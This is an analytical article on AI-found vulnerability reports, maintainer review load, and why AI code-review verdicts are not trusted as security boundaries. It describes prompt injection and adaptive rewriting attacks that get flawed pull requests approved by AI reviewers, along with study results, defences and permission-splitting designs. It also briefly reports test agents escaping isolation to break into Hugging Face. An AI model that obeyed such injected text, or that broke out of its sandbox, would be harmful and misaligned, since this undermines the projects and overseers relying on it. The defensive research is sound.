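GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to reduce both kinds of work in a pilot, which GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) presented in November. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model, part of its MDASH system, first scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a specific fix before the maintainers received a private report.

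The pilot covered six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November, the maintainers had received 99 reports and fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in an official release.

A fix rate of 56% within the pilot is strong evidence that most of the reports were worth sending. It is also much higher than the 12% of reported Glasswing findings known to be patched in early November. The supplied solutions may not explain the whole gap, because the six pilot projects also had support from a GitHub security fund and far fewer reports to deal with.

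The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks, or 12 days in all. That comes to about an hour of work for each report sent if one person worked at a time, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked throughout. At either rate, checking the 37,966 candidates in Anthropic's November count would take one person many years.

The maintainers' comments were favourable. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports were much quicker to deal with. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck was now fixing bugs rather than finding them. At curl, judging reports takes longest, so the same help won't suit every project. The pilot also didn't measure how much time maintainers saved. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside these results, which gives it a reason to present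 them well.

Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet also supplies fixes and operates on a larger scale. Across 70 projects, Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes merged, with another 213 fixes awaiting a decision. The confirmed two thirds is a lower bound on precision, because maintainers may not have judged all the other reports yet. Even with this help, the number of merged fixes is only about a third of the number of confirmed bugs.

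Someone also has to review each fix, which Catanzaro calls "more unwelcome work for overworked maintainers". The helpers also have queues. In a separate effort, GitHub had more than 800 candidates in its triage pipeline and had disclosed just over 20.

### Tired reviewers and trusting reviewers

A team with 43.5 hours of work and 30 hours available can either let reports wait or spend about 30% less time on each. Spending less time makes mistakes more likely, and the kind of mistake depends on what reviewers have come to expect.

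When most reports are false, a tired reviewer may reject a real one out of habit. Stenberg describes "the burnout of saying 'This isn't real' many times a day". When most reports are real, reviewers are tempted to approve them all. A reviewer could be right 95% of the time without adding any information, either by approving everything in a queue where 95% of reports are real or by rejecting everything in a queue where only 5% are.

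Over-trust is hard to notice from the results. Suppose a tool delivers 90 real findings and 10 false ones. A careful reviewer might let 1 false finding through, and a trusting one 6. If both kept all the real findings, precision would be about 99% for the careful reviewer and 94% for the trusting one, and both would look excellent. A team could measure the difference by adding findings it already knows to be real or false to the queue, including a few convincing false ones.

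People are already passing on claims that they can't judge. Robinson told Axios that many people who report flaws now lack the basic knowledge to answer maintainers' questions about them. Catanzaro sees inexperienced people paste in a model's output without understanding it, sometimes with an invented record of a crash. He considers such inventions unusual but "not uncommon". These reports all had human approval in the sense that a person decided to send them, but that approval is of little use as a check if the person couldn't have recognised a mistake.

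These accounts, like Stenberg's, come from people with long experience of handling reports, not from experiments. They don't show how often a competent reviewer wrongly accepts or rejects a finding, or how much the error rate changes after a long day.

### Who should do the checking?

One answer is that whoever runs the model should check its findings before reporting them. The work then falls on the person who chose to create it rather than on maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot shows that this can work well when a company pays experts to do the checking.

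But it has drawbacks as a rule for everyone. Catanzaro points out that reporting a flaw is voluntary, so a reporter who has to do more work may give up or publish the flaw somewhere else. He objects most to asking people to rewrite AI-generated reports in their own words, which could take months for a hundred bugs and might leave the maintainer with less information. He also opposes bans on AI-generated reports, because most vulnerability reports now come from AI and a ban would exclude nearly all of them.

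Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. Of the 1,129 it had sent this way by May, Mythos Preview rated only 175 high or critical. A maintainer who knows the code may be able to dismiss a false finding in minutes, while an outside firm would have to learn the program first. This approach makes sense for a team with time to spare and, unlike the flood of reports that curl received, requires the team's consent.

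Maintainers who agree to receive unfiltered findings have to remove the false ones themselves, and they need an easy way to withdraw that consent. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical findings that Anthropic had reported, and these flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Letting each project limit its number of open reports would protect maintainers better than a single decision to accept everything.

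Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, questions whether outside reports still deserve special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he explains that projects used to owe researchers a quick answer because researchers offered rare insight and kept the flaw secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both run models that are about as good as almost any researcher, so the insight is no longer scarce and the secrecy protects much less. The hard part is deciding which findings are real. Valsorda argues that a stranger can't help much with that, since a project's security inbox contains about as much noise as a model's raw output. He would rather projects ran the models themselves, as part of the automatic tests on each code change.

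*Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 of its repositories over three days in August with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The foundation reports few false positives, and it attached a drafted and separately reviewed patch to each finding. Each project then decides what a finding means for its own code and when to fix it. The foundation orders the reports by how people use the software instead of relying on the severity label alone.

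Companies that scan their own code can fix vulnerabilities quickly too. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to users fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to disclose the flaws to volunteers.

Valsorda's argument is strongest for flaws that any good model will find and weaker for the rest. In the Conduit study, even the model with the widest coverage missed many of the known security flaws, and some were found by only one model. A project that ignored incoming reports because it had run its own scan would miss some real vulnerabilities. Catanzaro therefore wants GNOME's projects to run scans and read reports. Valsorda was uncomfortable with curl's month-long pause, although he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect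 users.

Running the model also takes money and time that a project with one or two maintainers may not have. But it lets them control the pace, which they can't do when other people send them reports. They can scan the most exposed part of the program first and stop when they have as many findings as they can fix that month. The flaws they haven't looked for remain, however, and attackers can run the same scan.

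## Why is a model's verdict not used as a trust boundary?

A project with more findings than reviewers could let a model decide which findings to drop, which to report and which changes to merge. Many tools already drop the findings their verifier rejects, but the systems described here leave merging to a person. They do so partly because models make errors and partly because an attacker may be choosing what the model reads.

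### A filter and a boundary

A filter reduces the average number of errors among the cases it actually receives, while a trust boundary has to hold for every case anyone could send, including those designed to get through. The length check in the photo program's header.c is meant as a boundary, so it would be a vulnerability if it stopped only 99% of oversized pictures. It returns the same result for a 300-byte picture every time, and no text in the file can change that result.

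A model that is right 99% of the time would still be an excellent filter. Suppose honest contributors send the photo program 1,000 changes a year, and 20 of them contain an accidental flaw. The model flags nearly all of the 20, plus about 10 of the sound changes. A maintainer who closely reads only the flagged changes has about 30 to read each year instead of 1,000, and the model misses a flaw about once every five years.

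Now suppose one contributor wants a flaw in the program and varies the change after each rejection. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such attempt at under $2, so 300 attempts would cost less than $600.

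An attacker can test changes in private, because anyone can buy access to the models and open-source projects often publish their review instructions. A maintainer who saw 50 rejected changes from one account would block it long before the 300th, but the project sees only the version that passed.

The 1% a model misses may not be random, either. If most of those misses involve one kind of flaw, an attacker who knows this may need only one attempt. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewing models blocked a harmful change because of its security flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored above 80% on SQL injection, but only 30% and 20%, respectively, on code that uses memory after freeing it. The test set left out the easiest cases, so the scores understate ordinary performance, but the gap between flaw types would still matter to an attacker choosing which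 kind to use.

### Text written by the person under suspicion

On GitHub, contributors propose changes through pull requests. The reviewer reads the new code, its comments, the description and any replies, nearly all of which the contributor wrote. A contributor to the photo program might state in a comment above a new call to the copying function that the caller has already checked the length. Honest programmers often write such comments, which are useful when true.

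This text can mislead a model in two ways. The first is prompt injection, in which the model takes a passage in the material it is reading as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the material as one stream of text. The second is a false argument that the change is safe. Training a model to ignore instructions in the material doesn't protect it from false arguments, because a reviewer has to consider the contributor's explanation to understand the change.

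Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern in AI review tools in which untrusted text goes into a prompt and the workflow then acts on the model's output. In more advanced setups, the same agent can edit files and create commits, so misleading it can do more damage than a wrong approval would.

Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) introduced a GitHub action that automatically reviews every new pull request. The instructions in its repository, *claude-code-security-review*, include a warning that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. This makes it least suitable for changes from strangers, which a project would most like to have checked. Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that makes outside contributors' changes wait for a maintainer's approval before the action runs, so a person decides whom to trust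 before the model reads anything.

Someone hoping for a bounty also gains if a triage model accepts a false vulnerability report, and can rewrite a rejected report and resubmit it. A company that scans code written by its own staff faces less risk of deliberate deception, although most software includes outside libraries.

### How much hostile text changes a verdict

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) found that comments falsely vouching for code had little effect on whether models detected its flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and added such comments to them. Across eight models, detection changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not test attackers who revise them after seeing a verdict.

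In March 2026, Cloudflare researchers found scripts on the company's hosting platform that contained thousands of lines of this kind of text, addressed to AI reviewers. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), they added similar notices to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. On average, the models detected 67% of the scripts without notices. Detection fell to 53% when the notices made up a small part of a script and rose to 99% when they made up much of it, because so many reassurances looked suspicious. File size had a larger effect than the notices. With or without them, the models caught nearly all the small scripts but only 12% to 18% of the largest.

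Attackers do much better when they adapt to rejections. Alexopoulos's team made private copies of 20 real projects and proposed changes that undid the fixes for 33 known flaws. With no explanation attached, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, rejected 13 of 16. Prewritten reassurances gave no lasting advantage in 264 tests and sometimes raised suspicion. When the team then had a model rewrite the explanation after each rejection, the tools approved 32 of the 33 changes. An attacker needs only one approval, even though the tools withdrew a quarter to a third of the approvals when they reviewed the changes again.

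Newer reviewers resist persuasion better. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tried this method on 159 known flaws, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer and at most five rounds each. It succeeded 8% of the time. The two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because the newer reviewer could run code and had orders to inspect every changed part itself. Gong's team also tested an attacker that could revise the code in response to the reviewer's objections. An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the change and an exploit still worked on the approved version:

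| What the attacker could revise | Successful attacks on Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|
| Comments in the code | 1.3% |
| The description | 8.2% |
| The code | 20.8% |
| The code and replies to the reviewer | 22.6% |
| The code and the description | 25.8% |
| The code, the description and replies | 44.0% |

With code changes alone, the attacker's success rate rose from 6% after one round to 21% after five, a much steeper rise than in the invented example. The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only that the reviewer had rejected the change, the success rate after five rounds was 12%. A project could tell strangers less about why it rejected their work, but honest contributors need those explanations. GPT-5.5 let through 16% of the code revisions and 1% of the text-only attacks.

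In *CyberDual* (2026), Yang, Lee and colleagues had attacking agents hide new flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used libraries. The attacker started with a known flaw and a working exploit, and got no feedback from the reviewers. Three reviewing agents missed 9% to 15% of the 1,088 working attacks. When the flaw lay among dozens of real commits, they missed 17% to 24%, depending on the reviewer.

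### What the defences add

Removing the contributor's text before the review works well against persuasion. In Alexopoulos's experiment, it restored the rejection in 28 of the 32 successful attacks, and the other four had also passed with no explanation attached. Cloudflare also recommends removing comments. But Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models miss more flaws, since honest comments help them follow the code. A project could run one review with the text and one without, and hold the change if either review flags a problem. These measures don't help if the attacker revises the code instead of the text.

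Thornton's best defence gave the model warnings from a rule-based scanner, which raised detection to 96.9%. But Thornton built the test from flaws that such scanners can find, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

Gong's team took the 33 code revisions that had fooled Sonnet 5 and ran the attacks again against stricter reviewers:

| Reviewer | Attacks stopped (of 33) |
|---|---|
| A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 |
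| Sonnet 5 with a rule-based scanner | 20 |
| Sonnet 5, told to recheck the whole change every round | 22 |
| Sonnet 5, told to look for the root cause | 23 |
| Sonnet 5, given a working exploit to run | 29 |

These gains are probably smaller than they look, because the team didn't rerun the ordinary reviewer on the same attacks. In other experiments that gave the attacker extra ways to respond, the ordinary reviewer still stopped between 9 and 16 of these 33 flaws, presumably because verdicts vary between runs. Compared with that rough baseline, 18 is a small improvement and 23 a moderate one. Running an exploit worked best, but a project rarely has an exploit for a flaw it doesn't know about.

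A model can also fail to give any verdict. Some of the models Cloudflare tested returned garbled answers or refusals when given very large amounts of hostile text. A tool that blocks a change only when it reads the word "malicious" would let the change through in these cases, so it has to treat a missing verdict as no approval.

### Splitting the powers

Since nobody can guarantee the verdict, working systems limit what a wrong one can do. They divide the work among agents and give each only the permissions its task requires:

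| Agent | What it can do | What it can't do | Harm it could still do if misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Examine a finding and try to disprove it | File findings of its own | Reject a real flaw |
| Judge | Read the evidence and give a verdict | Run commands or contact other systems | Give a wrong verdict |
| Tester | Attack a copy of the program | Change the original | Produce a false result, or try to get out |
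| Fixer | Write a patch on a separate branch | Merge it | Propose a bad patch |

Cloudflare places these limits on its verifier and fixer. The verifier cannot file findings, because some would then enter the system without an independent check. Cloudflare's triage system writes nothing to production until a person has approved a trial run.

The security company ProjectDiscovery has a judge of this kind in Neo, its agent for finding and testing vulnerabilities. The judge can read files and notes left by the agent that did the search, but it can't run a command, send a web request or open a browser. It hands each finding to a separate verifier that can. Some of what the judge reads comes from the systems under attack and may contain hostile text. Without tools, a misled judge can't leak a password or attack another machine, though its verdict can still be wrong. The verifiers have tools, so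 they need a closed environment.

For pull requests, Neo adds a gate written in ordinary code. It asks six questions about each finding:

1. Does an attacker control the input?
2. Can that input reach the code?
3. Does it arrive at a dangerous operation?
4. Do the program's own checks stop it?
5. Does the framework stop it?
6. What would the attacker gain?

Each answer is recorded as proven, blocked, insufficient or unknown. Neo drops the finding if any answer is insufficient or a required one is blocked, and for the most serious findings all six must be proven. The rules are fixed, but the answers still depend on somebody or something judging the code. The gate also discards doubtful findings, which is sensible when it only decides whether to post a comment. If it decided whether to merge the change, discarding those findings could let an attacker's code through.

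Ordinary code has to enforce these limits, because an instruction such as "never merge" is just text in the prompt, and hostile text can override it. If the fixer's account lacks permission to merge, the fixer can't merge, whatever text is in its prompt. Anthropic takes this approach in Claude Code's manual mode, where a command that matches no rule the user has set needs the user's approval by default.

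Code that enforces a trust boundary can also be wrong. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that a faulty permission check in another of Anthropic's GitHub actions let text from outsiders pass as trusted input. In the worst case, an attacker could have put malicious code into the action itself and reached the projects that use it. Anthropic could fix that check and release the new version to everyone, but there is no comparable fix for a model's susceptibility to persuasive arguments.

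The test environment needs its own limits because it runs attacks on purpose. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Yang's team ran its agents in containers behind a firewall, gave the reviewers no web access, and deleted the exploit and other answers before each review. Practical needs can weaken such barriers. Cloudflare found that its sandbox would start inside Docker, a common container system, only with two of Docker's protections switched off. Software can also rebuild some of Cloudflare's environments without human involvement when an agent adds a missing tool to the wishlist. That is reasonable for a missing compiler,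 but a request for network access or production settings should go to a person, because granting it extends what the agent can reach.

### The objection that people fail too

Human approval has failed against real attackers. In 2024, a contributor who had done honest work on the compression tool xz for years put a backdoor into it, which reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions. An engineer discovered it by chance while investigating slow logins. Researchers at the University of Minnesota also showed that some deliberately flawed patches could get past the Linux kernel's reviewers. Reviewers also get tired, disagree and learn to trust a tool that is usually right. If a model catches more flaws than a tired volunteer, requiring the volunteer's approval may seem unjustified.

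The objection is right about accuracy, or at least nobody has refuted it. A model that catches 85% of deliberately hidden flaws may well do better than many human reviewers. Alexopoulos's team expects that people would find its invented explanations suspicious, but didn't test this. A maintainer who approves whatever the model approved adds no protection, since anything that gets past the model also gets past the maintainer.

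But an attacker can practise on a copy of a model before the real attempt, which isn't possible with a human maintainer. The xz attacker needed more than two years to put the backdoor in place. The agents in Yang's experiment produced a working hidden flaw in 87% of their attempts on long stretches of project history, typically with output equivalent to tens of thousands of words. Even if a person and a model had the same error rate, an attacker could find the model's errors in advance much more easily.

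An error in a shared model can also affect more projects than one reviewer's error. Suppose 1,000 projects each receive a similar flawed change, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of passing it. If the reviewers judge independently, about 50 projects merge the flaw. If all the projects use the same model with the same instructions and get the same answer, either all of them merge it or none do. The average is still 50, but an attacker who has tested changes against the model beforehand will send only one that passes. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, and one compromised library can reach thousands of programs, as xz nearly did.

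Using several models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Yang's experiment, a model from another company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed, but 28 attacks got past all three reviewers. Based on the published miss rates, only about four would have done so if the reviewers had failed independently within each of the experiment's three settings.

Human sign-off makes someone accountable for a change. A maintainer who approves it can explain the decision, answer for it if it was wrong, and lose the right to approve other changes. The company that sells the model has usually not agreed to answer for a particular merge, so without human sign-off it may be unclear who has to repair the damage. Accountability doesn't make the maintainer's verdict more likely to be right, and it is a weak reason to require approval where little can go wrong. Maintainers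 can also remember that a contributor has become oddly insistent, while a verifier with a fresh context lacks that history unless someone supplies it.

### What could go ahead without approval

How much can go wrong depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. By that standard, many steps don't need a person:

| Action | If the verdict is wrong | Could it go ahead without approval? |
|---|---|---|
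| Sort findings and group duplicates | A finding waits too long | Yes, with a record |
| Run a test in a closed, disposable environment | The run is wasted | Yes |
| Draft a fix on a separate branch | Someone deletes the branch | Yes |
| Hold a change for a person to read | The contributor waits | Yes |
| Drop a finding about trusted code | A flaw stays in place | Yes, if people recheck a sample |
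| Dismiss an objection to a stranger's change | An attack may succeed | No |
| Report a flaw privately to another project | Maintainers lose hours | Only if they have agreed |
| Give an agent more access | The agent can reach other systems | No |
| Merge a change | Users may install it before anyone notices | Usually not |
| Publish a flaw | Attackers can use it | No |

A model can therefore be allowed to block a merge even when it isn't allowed to approve one. A mistaken hold delays the merge but doesn't let flawed code reach users, as a mistaken approval can. The delays might be tolerable, since in Gong's experiment six reviewer configurations each examined the developers' real fixes for the same 33 flaws and approved every fix, with no false holds in 198 reviews. The projects had already accepted those fixes, though, so ordinary contributions would probably cause more false holds.

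Merging is the hardest case to classify. A developer can reverse a merge in the repository within minutes, but not on the computers of people who have already installed the new version. A company might reasonably skip approval for a small fix to an internal tool if it releases the fix to a few machines at a time and can quickly restore the old version. Maintainers of a software library that anyone can download have a much stronger reason to read the change first, because they can't restore the old version on their users' computers.
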